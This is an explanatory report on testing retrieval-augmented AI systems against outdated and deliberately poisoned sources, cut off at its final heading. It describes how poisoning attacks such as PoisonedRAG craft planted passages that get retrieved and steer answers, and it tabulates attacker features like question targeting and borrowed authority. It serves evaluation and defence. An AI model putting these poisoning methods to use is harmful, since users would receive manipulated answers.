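# Evaluating retrieval-augmented systems that draw on unreliable or poisoned sources

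## How retrieval systems inherit errors from their sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages that look relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Web search engines with AI-written summaries work this way, as do many customer-service assistants and tools for searching a company's files. RAG lets a model use information that is newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also makes the answer depend on whoever wrote the documents. A document may be wrong because its author made a mistake or never updated it, or because somebody planted or altered it to steer the answer. Honest and planted errors need different fixes, but the scores that most developers use to test RAG systems do not distinguish between them.

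### From a question to an answer

Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's online assistant, "How long do I have to return a pair of shoes?" The shop allows thirty days.

Before the question arrives, the shop collects its policy pages, its help articles and posts from a forum where customers answer one another. Software cuts these documents into short passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name. An encoder, a separate small language model, then turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

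When the customer types the question, the retriever turns it into an embedding too and compares it with every passage's embedding, often by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It returns the k passages with the highest scores, known as the top-k, where k is small, commonly five. The system copies those passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them, and the model writes, "You have thirty days." *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how commercial systems often add stages to this basic chain, such as rewriting the question before the search or re-ranking the passages after it.

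Comparing embeddings measures only how close two texts are in meaning. A passage that gives sixty days for returning shoes is about as close to the customer's question as one that gives thirty. The page's date and author have no effect unless the builder adds them.

The model also has stored knowledge, meaning facts it learned during training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it sits in the model's parameters. The model may have learned that shops commonly allow about a month for returns, or its training data may have included an old copy of this shop's policy. Stored knowledge can supply the answer when retrieval fails. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

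Lewis and colleagues found that their system mostly followed its documents. They took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018 and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The system named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly when it used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but only 4% when it used a 2016 copy. They presented this as an advantage, since an operator can update the system by swapping the documents, without retraining it. They described the document store as "human-writable" for the same reason. However, people can also neglect such a store or tamper with it.

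Retrieved documents can lead a model to abandon answers it would otherwise get right. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested this with 100 questions about common misconceptions. Without any documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. When given three false passages per question, GPT-4o lost 56.8% of those correct answers and Llama lost 56.3%. When the three passages came straight from Wikipedia and were meant to be accurate, the models still lost 37.8% and 41.7%, so most of the loss occurred even without planted falsehoods. An automatic search had picked the Wikipedia passages, and some were probably incomplete or irrelevant. The test is small and both models date from 2024, but it shows why evaluators need to know how a system behaves on ordinary documents before attributing its errors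 to bad ones.

### An old page and a planted page

Suppose the shoe shop from the earlier example cut its return period from sixty days to thirty last spring but left the old help article online. The retriever finds the article, and the model answers a customer's question with the old sixty-day period. The article is *unreliable content*, which is wrong, outdated or incomplete but not intended to manipulate the system.

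In another version of the story, the shop did remove the old article, but a customer whose shoes are fifty days old wants a refund. He writes a forum post in the style of an official notice, giving the return period as sixty days, and waits for the assistant to pick it up. His post is *compromised content*, meaning anything someone has planted or altered to steer the system's answers. Such content is also commonly called "poisoned". Sixty days is his *target answer*, the false answer that the planted document is meant to produce.

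The assistant replies with the same sentence in both stories. The customer cannot tell from the screen which one happened, and it may be impossible to tell from the wording of the passage either.

Outdated sources do considerable harm even when nobody has tampered with them. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences where a fact had changed, then built 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. They gave 1 point for a correct reply, 0 for an admission of not knowing and minus 1 for a wrong reply. Scores fell by at least 20% when the retriever returned an outdated passage along with the current one. When it returned only outdated passages, the models scored worse than when it found nothing useful, because they confidently gave the old answer instead of tending to admit that they did not know. This happened even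 though the prompt included today's date and the date of each document's last edit, and told the models to prefer the newest information. The study tested open models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current systems.

### Where the attack success rate comes from

Research on planted documents has a measure of its own, the *attack success rate* (ASR). It is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the target answer:

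ASR = (attacked questions answered with the target answer) ÷ (all attacked questions)

Security researchers had used the phrase for other attacks on machine learning, but its standard use for RAG goes back to Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024). *PoisonedRAG* describes an attacker who picks some questions, picks a false answer for each, and adds a few texts to the collection. In one example, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the target answer is "Tim Cook". In the more restrictive version, the attacker cannot read the collection or query the retriever or the model.

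A planted text works only if the retriever ranks it among the top k and the model then takes its answer from it. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate piece of text for each condition and joined the two. To produce the target answer, they had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words and checked that a model shown only that passage would give that answer, which took fewer than three attempts on average. To get the passage retrieved, they put the question itself at the front, since no text resembles a question more closely than the question does. The shoe customer could do the same by opening his post with "How long do I have to return a pair of shoes?"

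The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three public datasets. For each question, they planted five texts among millions of genuine ones and set the retriever to return five passages. They counted an attack as successful if the system's response contained the target answer anywhere in its text. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack success rates on the three datasets were 97%, 99% and 91%. The researchers also graded a sample by hand and mostly got similar figures, though for GPT-4 the hand count was 92% and the automatic count was 97%. Without an attack, the system answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly.

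These results made the attack famous, but they are now mainly of historical interest. The attackers planted five texts and the system retrieved five passages, so the false texts filled nearly the whole prompt. On the first dataset, 96% of what the model read was planted, which left it almost no true information to compare. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, later ran the same attack on questions from that dataset in their own set-up and measured an ASR of 62%. When they added more passages containing the correct answer to the collection, the rate fell to 11%. An ASR therefore depends on the collection and settings as well as the attack. It has other faults as a summary, but it gave the field a measure that anyone could compute.

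### Why a faithful answer can be false

Most teams that build RAG systems use a handful of quality scores and never compute an ASR. *AI Assurance* (2026) lists the four scores most widely used in industry: context precision (whether the retrieved passages are relevant), context recall (whether they contain everything the answer needs), answer relevancy (whether the answer addresses the question) and faithfulness (whether the passages support the answer).

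Faithfulness matters most here. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way of computing it. A language model breaks the answer into separate statements and decides whether each one follows from the retrieved passages. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total. Suppose the shop's assistant replies, "You have sixty days to return the shoes, and you need the receipt." If either the old article or the forum post contains both statements, the score is a perfect 1.0.

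The faithfulness score can even reward the wrong behaviour. If a model reads the sixty-day passage but correctly answers "thirty days" from its stored knowledge, its faithfulness is zero because no retrieved passage supports the answer. Tuning the system to raise this score would train it to rely on the forum post.

Es and colleagues designed their faithfulness test for situations where nobody has written out the correct answers, which is normal for a company with thousands of its own documents. The test is a sensible way to look for hallucination, where a model makes claims that its documents do not contain. But without correct answers, it can only compare the reply with the passages, so it cannot detect errors in the passages themselves. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect passage. *Trustworthy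 RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to attacks, noting that a system that answers faithfully from a poisoned document scores well while giving compromised answers.

Tools also define faithfulness differently, which makes it even harder to rely on. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a tool that counts an answer as faithful if it does not contradict the passages. Every search method scored about 0.9. Removing the passages raised the score to 0.978, because there was nothing left to contradict. Under the Ragas definition, which requires support from the passages, the same answers should have scored close to zero.

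The other three scores are of limited help. A false passage about returning shoes is still relevant, so context precision is high. The reply addresses the question, so answer relevancy is also high; Es and colleagues state that their version of this score ignores factual accuracy. Context recall can reveal a problem if the tester supplies the true answer, because "thirty days" will be missing from the passages, but the result looks like a failed search. *ragR* (2026), a software package built on these four scores, presents them as a way to tell retrieval failures from generation failures. In the shoe shop example, neither component malfunctioned, because the search found a page on the right subject and the model reported it accurately.

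Evaluators can address this by writing out the correct answers and scoring correctness as well as faithfulness. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition that graded every entry on both. An answer that is faithful but wrong suggests that the error came from the documents. The two scores don't show how the error got into the documents, however, because the sixty-day reply is faithful and wrong whether it came from the neglected article or the planted post.

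### Why the cause matters to whoever has to fix it

An operator who knows only that the assistant gave a wrong answer does not know what to fix. If the error came from the old help article, the shop needs better curation, with an owner and review dates for each page and regular deletion of outdated material. If it came from the forum post, the shop needs to control who can add text to the collection, record who did, and detect planted text. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats reliability and safety against attackers as separate subjects.

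A fix for one kind of bad source can fail on another or make the problem worse. Favouring recent pages should help with the old article, although Ouyang and colleagues still found substantial harm in tests on a search engine that already marked down older documents. The same fix backfires with the forum post, which may be the newest document in the collection. *AuditKIT* (2026), a testing toolkit for regulated settings such as banking, separately checks whether documents were current on the day of the decision and whether the system stayed within the user's access rights. A freshly planted post could pass both checks. Locking down the forum would do nothing about an outdated article that the shop published itself.

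Detection is the harder part of the security work. Giri and colleagues built a detector that looks for suspicious features in retrieved passages, and it caught every planted text that contained an explicit instruction to the model. It caught none in which the attacker had only swapped a name or a number, an edit that could change thirty days to sixty. Each test had only about 15 poisoned samples, so the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%. Still, a swap leaves very little in the text to find, and evidence of tampering is more likely to be in the edit history or the access log.

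Repairs for inaccurate content and for untrustworthy sources overlap. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding more correct passages, which is ordinary curation, cut the attack's success from 62% to 11%. The two problems can also occur separately, since an intruder may control a page whose contents are still accurate. To find out which problem a system has, an evaluator must therefore vary the accuracy of the content and the trustworthiness of its source separately. No published study appears to do this in full, though most of the parts for such a test already exist.

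## Labelling content quality and source trust separately

To vary content and source separately, an evaluator has to label every test document twice, once for whether the passage is right and once for whether its source deserves trust. The two labels need different evidence. The evaluator can check the shoe shop's returns page against the shop's actual policy to see whether the page is right, but needs the site's access records to see whether an intruder has been editing it.

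### Rating what a passage says

A content label applies to a passage, a question and a date together. A page about returning shoes is no help with a question about delivery, and a correct statement can go out of date. For the question about the shop's return period, a usable rubric has four checks:

| Check | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives the period correctly | Gives a period the shop has never offered |
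| Date | Describes the policy in force when the customer asks | Describes last year's policy |
| Completeness | Mentions that the shoes must be unworn | Leaves that condition out |
| Relevance | Covers returns of shoes | Covers refunds on gift cards |

"Date" here means the period a passage describes, which may differ from its publication date. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* that a new article can repeat a policy that has lapsed, and an old one can describe a rule that still applies.

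The evaluator then combines the four ratings into a single label, sound or faulty. An average would hide serious faults, because a passage that gives the wrong number of days but passes the other three checks would score 75%. Zhong and colleagues, who describe a search system at the Chinese company Baidu, base the overall rating on the weakest one. That rule also suits a test, provided the evaluator keeps the four separate ratings, because a system may handle irrelevant passages well but outdated ones badly.

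Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, offer a more detailed rubric for web pages. It has eight metrics, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Metric | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | Answers the question fully | Does not match the question |
| Factual accuracy | Cites primary sources for its claims | Contains false or harmful claims |
| Objectivity | Neutral in tone | Propaganda |
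| Freshness | Recently updated, or right for the period in question | Old enough to be wrong |
| Author accountability | Named author with credentials that readers can check | Fake or missing author |
| Ownership accountability | Open about owners and funding | Hidden owner |
| Domain authority | Long-established site with a good name | Known scam or disinformation site |
| Layout clarity | Easy to read, with few advertisements | Advertisements or overlays block the text |

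Jin and colleagues applied the rubric to 3,996 sources that twelve systems returned for 100 questions. Eight were language models with web search, and the others were Google and three search tools built for AI. GPT-5 came first with a weighted score of 89.1 out of 100, and the other eleven scored between 78.3 and 83.4. GPT-5 led on accuracy and on all three accountability and authority metrics, but Google's results were slightly more relevant. The ranking is dated because the models are from 2024 and 2025. One co-author also works for the company behind Gensee, the tool in third place.

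Scores for relevance, accuracy and objectivity tended to rise and fall together, as did scores for author, owner and domain. Freshness had almost no correlation with the other metrics. This supports rating content and source separately, but the method may have produced some of the pattern, because a language model scored the content metrics in one prompt and the author, owner and domain metrics in another.

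The rubric also needs changes before it can supply two independent labels. A page gets the top accuracy score only if it cites primary sources such as government or scientific sites, so a forum post that correctly gives thirty days cannot earn full marks. An evaluator should score the claim itself and use the source label to record how reputable its references are. The automatic grading also needs checking. On the 45 pages that two graduate students had also graded, the model's accuracy scores were off by 0.37 points on average and its freshness scores by 0.91. Jin and colleagues took the model's worked examples from those same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages could be larger.

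### Reputation and integrity

Source trust has two parts that are easy to confuse. *Reputation* is what people expect of a source from its record and standing. *Integrity* is whether the source is still under its owner's honest control. The SourceBench metrics cover reputation thoroughly, and the grading model is instructed to automatically give any .gov or .edu site the top score for domain authority. No metric covers integrity, although a page with malicious redirects would lose marks for layout.

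Attackers exploit this difference. TechRadar's *US government vaccine hub, other sites abused in cyberattack* describes how spammers took over a US health department vaccine-advice domain and filled it with thousands of AI-generated articles. They also hijacked sites linked to Stanford University and the radio network NPR. Graphika, a company that analyses online manipulation, found fraudulent customer-support documents on 14 websites that were probably compromised, including local government and university sites. Aurascape, a security vendor with an interest in the problem, reported in December 2025 that scammers had planted false airline phone numbers on such sites and AI assistants had then presented them as official. A rule that trusts every government and university domain would let many of these pages through.

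A source with a poor reputation can still be right. The customers on the shop's forum have no authority over its returns policy, but most of them can probably read it and describe it correctly.

Evaluators can easily label integrity in a test they build, because they know which documents they planted or altered and can record it at the time. For real documents, they need the edit history, the access log or the owner's own copy for comparison. If none of these is available, the accurate label is "unknown", because treating the document as uncompromised would make the system look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

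### Why rating the answers is not enough

Labelling sources takes work, which a team could skip if an ordinary review of the answers revealed the bad sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The service was preparing to relaunch before an August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks.

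The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate and had the system answer each one twice, once using about 670 articles that the service's editors had approved between 2011 and 2013, and once using the open web. Five reviewers produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187) and 6% of the curated ones (16 of 262). The gap doesn't measure how much less trustworthy the web is, because reviewers could flag curated articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Einarsson and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two rates directly. An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking the same questions about every document.

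Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Web answers with a flagged source read nearly as well as the others. They addressed the question 90% of the time, against 93% for the rest, kept to a suitable scope 90% of the time against 95%, and read well in Icelandic 73% of the time against 83%. None of these gaps was statistically significant, but with only 187 answers the study could have missed a modest difference. The gap was larger in reviewers' overall judgement. They considered 47% of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits, against 81% of the others. Reviewing the answers alone would therefore catch some source problems and miss others.

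Answers from the curated collection addressed the question only 48.5% of the time, against 91.5% for the web, mostly because the old articles did not cover the subject and the model reported this. Among answers that did address the question, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Telling the model to prefer a list of trusted sites did little to improve the web answers' sources. In a separate experiment, the instruction raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%.

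These flags mostly measure reputation. In the reviewers' 77 written comments on web sources, the most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, or that the system should have cited the original source. The comments closest to addressing integrity were a handful of objections to Wikipedia, mainly because anyone can edit it.

### Keeping factual support apart from provenance

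A source with an honest owner and accurate content can still have a stake in the answer. For example, a shoe-review site may publish accurate measurements but earn commission on sales. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose checking for such interests after retrieval and before the model writes its answer. They assess a passage's *provenance*, meaning where it comes from and what its publisher stands to gain, separately from its relevance and whether it supports the claim.

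They score a page together with a question, because the review site has a stake in "Which running shoes should I buy?" and none in "Who invented the shoelace?" A reviewer rates four things from 0 to 1: the publisher's incentive (I), how strongly the page pushes one view (A), how poorly it discloses its interest (O), and how independent it appears (P). The score is their geometric mean:

score = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

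If the review site is rated 1 for incentive, 0.75 for advocacy, 0.5 for poor disclosure and 0.75 for apparent independence, its score is about 0.73. If it fully disclosed its commission, the poor disclosure rating would drop to zero and so would the whole score, even though the incentive would be the same. The score sets priorities for review and doesn't measure accuracy, so a disinterested page full of mistakes would also score zero.

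A high score does not mean that a page is wrong, so the system can pass the page to the model, pass it with a note about the publisher's interest, exclude it, or send it to a person for review. Pages with missing evidence go to review.

Excluding high-scoring pages would discard much of the evidence. In a pilot with 200 real pages for 20 questions, 72 of the 186 pages that reviewers could rate scored 0.5 or more. Removing them would have left 61.7% of the evidence, counting higher-ranked pages more heavily. A stricter cut-off of 0.4 would have left 45.9%. Zhou and colleagues generated no answers, so they cannot show that scoring or removing pages improves what users read. Only one person rated each page. The score also offers little protection against tampering, since a hijacked university page may show no commercial interest. The score is best recorded as a note beside the integrity label.

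### Crossing the two labels

Each document gets one label for its content (sound or faulty) and one for its source (compromised or uncompromised), so the test has four cells. A source counts as compromised if someone has taken it over or set it up to steer the system's answers.

| | Uncompromised source | Compromised source |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound content** | The shop's current returns page, which gives thirty days. Tests whether the system uses good evidence. | The same page after an intruder has stolen an editor's password but before they have changed the text. Tests wrongful rejection. |
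| **Faulty content** | The old help article, which still gives sixty days. Tests resistance to honest error. | The returns page after the intruder has changed thirty days to sixty. Tests resistance to manipulation. |

Work on outdated documents, such as the Wikipedia study by Ouyang and colleagues, belongs in the bottom left cell. PoisonedRAG and the attacks that followed it belong in the bottom right.

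Attack-only tests omit the top right cell, which can make a crude defence look excellent. A filter that rejected every document would bring the attack success rate close to zero but leave the assistant with nothing to answer from. *ReliableRAG* (2026), which scores documents for credibility, guards against this by reporting the share of legitimate documents that a filter wrongly rejects (the false-positive rate) alongside the share of bad documents it catches. The top right cell is a harder version of the same check, because the system has a real reason for suspicion. An operator may sensibly block everything from a stolen account until staff have looked at it, but the evaluator can still report the share of questions that the system stops answering correctly as a result.

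The two documents in the top row have identical text, so a system that receives only the text has no basis for treating them differently. The source can affect the result only if the system also receives information such as an edit log, a security alert or the name of the account that made the last change. An evaluator should therefore record what information about the source each system receives.

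### Adding the label that the system sees

Most systems never see a security log, but many see a site name or a description such as "official help centre". This *source label* may be misleading. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which ranks passages partly by how reliable their sources are, acknowledges that an attacker could fake the label and leaves that test for later work. Treating the label as a third factor doubles the grid to eight cells:

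| Content | Source | Visible label | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Uncompromised | Official | The shop's current returns page | Normal use of good evidence |
| Sound | Uncompromised | Forum | A customer correctly posts "thirty days" | Rejection of a true answer because of its modest source |
| Sound | Compromised | Official | The returns page, with an intruder in the editor's account | Loss of good evidence after a security alert |
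| Sound | Compromised | Forum | A scammer posts the true policy to build up a good record | Rejection of a true answer from a bad account |
| Faulty | Uncompromised | Official | The old help article | Too much faith in an official name |
| Faulty | Uncompromised | Forum | A customer misremembers the period as sixty days | Resistance to an ordinary mistake |
| Faulty | Compromised | Official | The intruder changes the returns page to sixty days | Resistance to a hijacked reputation |
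| Faulty | Compromised | Forum | A customer posts a fake notice giving sixty days | Resistance to a plain forgery |

The old help article and the fake forum notice from the earlier example are in the fifth and eighth rows. They differ in both source and label, so an evaluator who compared only those two could not tell which difference affected the system. The fifth and seventh rows differ only in source, and the seventh and eighth differ only in label.

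The number of conditions in designs like this grows quickly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examines how models weigh cues such as seniority and conflicts of interest, used 2,304. A team with a small budget could start with the four cells that carry an official label, because mistakes there are likely to do the most damage.

### Who should label, and how to check that they agree

Different people should assign the two labels. Someone who knows the subject should judge the content, which at the shop means whoever runs returns. Someone with access to the logs, or the person who built the test documents, should record the source's integrity. The content labellers should not see the source's name, since a famous name can make a weak claim look better. An invented name can replace it. *What Gets Cited* (2026), a study of which pages AI search engines cite, replaced the brand and publisher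 names in 100 blog posts this way and kept the facts unchanged. Labellers should also be allowed to skip any part whose accuracy they are unsure about, as were the four doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher who checked the test texts in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026).

At least two people should label a shared sample without seeing each other's work. Raw agreement between them can mislead when most documents are sound. Suppose two labellers each mark 90 of 100 passages as sound and 10 as faulty. They agree on 82 of the sound ones and 2 of the faulty ones, which makes 84% agreement. Two people guessing at those rates would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

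kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected score is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Einarsson and colleagues ran into this problem. Their reviewers agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations, but a multi-rater kappa was −0.21. The team preferred Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.66. In the example above, AC1 would be about 0.80. That seems too high, given that the labellers agreed on only 2 of the 18 passages that either called faulty, and this kind of test depends on the faulty passages. A better remedy is to choose a sample in which about half the passages are suspect, and to publish the raw counts with whichever statistic the evaluator prefers.

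Researchers have done less to check whether raters agree on source trust. Einarsson and colleagues had only six answers on which two reviewers had both flagged a source, too few to estimate reliability. Zhou and colleagues have described a check of their own ratings but have not run it. Two people would rate the same 40 archived pages, and their agreement would be measured with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In *Verified Misguidance*, an audit of citations by search-equipped chatbots, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 200 sampled items for every part of the scheme. Their agreement reached at least 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Panels of ten specialists also rated which types of source suit which subjects, since a personal blog may be fine for cooking but unfit for medicine.

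Labellers sometimes disagree because the truth is in dispute. Zhong and colleagues mark each claim as corroborated, contradicted or, when the evidence is thin or conflicting, unresolved. Evaluators should keep unresolved claims out of the eight cells, because a majority vote would treat an open question as settled. They can put those claims in a separate set, where a good answer reports the disagreement.

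Rewording the question can often bring a disputed subject back into the main test. For example, evaluators can replace "Would joining the EU be good for Iceland?", which has no agreed answer, with "What reasons do opponents give?", which has one. Rewording can also change the source label. One of the Icelandic reviewers flagged a page when an answer used it as evidence of fact, then called the same page "very appropriate" when the answer was describing the public debate.

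## Building test documents that change one property at a time

Pages collected from the web rarely differ in only one way. An honest page and a hijacked page about the same returns policy will usually also differ in length, date and wording, and any of these could explain why a system relied on one and not the other. An evaluator therefore has to write most of the documents for the eight cells, or edit real ones, so that each comparison changes a single property.

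### Choosing a question and its false answer

The questions need short, checkable answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) built a test collection from three public question sets, leaving out open-ended requests such as "Describe the various uses of forests to human beings", which often have no definitive answer.

Each question has one false answer, which every faulty document about it gives. If the shop's old help article gave sixty days and the forged notice gave two years, a system might reject the notice only because two years is implausible. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) describes a way to choose the false answer. If a question offers two options, the wrong one is the false answer. Otherwise, a language model suggests several candidates, a filter removes duplicates and rewordings of the correct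 answer, and one of the remaining candidates becomes the false answer.

The evaluator should write down the whole false claim, including its date and status. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about building rules. Some of the planted texts described invented amendments to real rules. Given these texts, the system sometimes gave the correct value but said that a newer, fabricated one had replaced it. Scoring only the value counted these answers as correct. For the shoe shop, an equivalent false claim would be "The return period used to be thirty days and is now sixty."

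Language models can write the documents quickly, but a person has to check them. Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini often resisted writing misinformation and sometimes put the correct answer back into a passage meant to be false, so they removed the failures by hand. The same model should also write the true passages, so that the false ones can't be recognised by their style.

### Turning an honest error into a planted one

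The wording of a false claim may not show whether it was an honest error or planted. The building-rules study found a similar overlap between ordinary failures and attacks. Even without an attacker, the system presented a rule not yet in force as current when the question did not ask about its status. The invented amendments relied on the same confusion between versions.

A test can therefore only compare texts with and without the features that attackers tend to use. The evaluator should name those features and add them one at a time to an ordinary mistake:

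| Version | What the evaluator adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Nothing | A customer posts, "You can return shoes for sixty days after delivery." |
| Question targeting | The question that customers are likely to ask | "How long do I have to return a pair of shoes? You can return shoes for sixty days after delivery." |
| Coordinated copies | More accounts making the same claim | Three accounts post the original sentence |
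| Persuasive wording | Apparent evidence | "You can return shoes for sixty days after delivery. I have sent back nine pairs and got a refund every time." |
| Borrowed authority | An official label | The original sentence appears under the name "Official help centre" |

A sixth version with all four features would resemble a real attack. Testing every combination takes 16 versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), but it can reveal features that matter only together. For example, persuasive wording cannot affect the answer unless the search finds the post, which may depend on whether the post targets the question.

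Published attack texts usually combine several features. Those in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* open with the question and the false claim, repeat the question's key terms and adopt a neutral, encyclopedic tone. Yigit-Sert asked a model for wrong explanations that sounded confident and academic. These texts are realistic attacks, but when one succeeds, the evaluator cannot tell how much the targeting or the tone contributed.

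None of the four features proves bad intent. Help pages often open with a customer's question, and honest mistakes spread when people copy them, so the evaluator should also add each feature to a correct post. If opening with the question helps the thirty-day post as much as the sixty-day one, a filter that penalised this feature would also remove useful help pages.

"Persuasive wording" also needs a narrower definition, because different kinds have very different effects. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, four sources in a workplace chat gave conflicting estimates, and the researchers presented one source's estimate in six ways, ranging from a bare number to a number with a sound method and valid statistics. Another version kept the sound method but gave impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the size of the survey. The researchers scored influence from 0 (the model's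 estimate matched the other sources) to 1 (it matched the source under test). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no influence, so an evaluator who tested only jargon might wrongly conclude that persuasive wording does not matter.

### Swapping the source label

To test a source label, the evaluator shows the same passages with different labels. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) ran each question with no labels, true labels and reversed labels. The labels identified each passage's author as a human or an AI. One measure was precision, the share of the model's citations that pointed to the passage containing the answer.

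In one test, a human had written the passage with the answer and an AI had rewritten the others. Llama 3 8B's precision was 53.5% without authorship labels, 59.9% with true labels and 44.8% with reversed ones, so the model favoured passages labelled as human-written. The share of correct answers changed by less than three percentage points, which suggests that the labels mainly affected which passages the model cited.

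Averages can understate a label's effect, because the label may help on one question and hurt on another. In the same test, true labels raised average precision by 6.4 points compared with no labels, but the average change per question, ignoring direction, was 17.7 points. Some of that change may be random variation between runs, so the evaluator should repeat the unlabelled run to measure how much results vary when the labels stay the same.

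Swapping the sources of two search results does not work if the text reveals the original source. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) therefore replaces every source name in a result's title and extract with "the website" and shows the assigned source only in the address field. Each pair of results appears in four versions, with the sources either original or swapped and the results in either order, so that every result appears with each source in each position.

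An evaluator can also keep the source's name and change only its reliability rating. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave fact-checking models 1,584 claims with evidence from sources rated for reliability, then swapped the high and low ratings. This changed between 4% and 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to 50% from a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking. One claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and two passages from the agency's website gave figures above 5,000. A model accepted the claim when the site had a high rating but judged the evidence insufficient when it had a low one.

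Whether that change is an error is debatable. Su and colleagues argue that ratings should affect a model's confidence and its decision to look for more evidence, but not its verdict, partly because an attacker could tamper with the ratings. However, an operator might reasonably want the system to withhold a verdict when all its sources have low ratings. Reversals from "supported" to "refuted" are harder to defend, especially when the ratings of all the highly rated sources drop together, because the evidence still points the same way. Such reversals made up 13% to 40% of the changed verdicts in the main test. An evaluator should count reversals separately from abstentions so that readers can apply either standard.

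The way a claim reaches the model also needs to stay constant. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) examines whether this matters with Claude Opus 5 by changing only the kind of message that contains an invented claim.

### Testing which sources a model follows

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) combined several of these controls in one large experiment to test which kind of source a model follows when two disagree. They used fictional facts and publications because a model may already have learned the real facts and a preference for real publications.

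They started with 373 invented people, places, organisations, products and other entities, each described in a table of facts. They then changed one fact at a time, usually moving numbers by no more than 20% and dates by no more than a year. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, which describes a small-business owner named Sarah Kim, the tables differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other.

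The researchers also invented four kinds of source: government bodies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers, named individuals and social media users. They tested 13 open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read both tables and chose one of two answers. Many models strongly favoured either the first or the second table, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

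The researchers measured how much the labels changed the probability that a model gave to one of the answers, A:

source preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

Suppose A is 1986. Without labels, a model gives it a probability of 0.60 when its table comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The researchers then label A's table as a government record and the other as a post by a social media user. The probabilities rise by 0.15 and 0.11, to 0.75 and 0.51, so the average preference for the government is 13 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 0.75 would greatly overestimate the label's effect, because the model already favoured A when its table came first.

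The researchers first checked that the invented material worked as intended. The models identified the type of source correctly at least 98% of the time. Without labels, the models chose the altered fact between 49% and 54% of the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible. Evaluators can run the same check on their own documents and replace any pair in which models choose one version far more than half the time.

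All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Because the models might have preferred any larger number, the researchers showed the same numbers labelled "Article ID" instead of "circulation", and the preference disappeared. Evaluators should use controls like this whenever a label contains something besides the property they want to test.

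### Controlling for repetition

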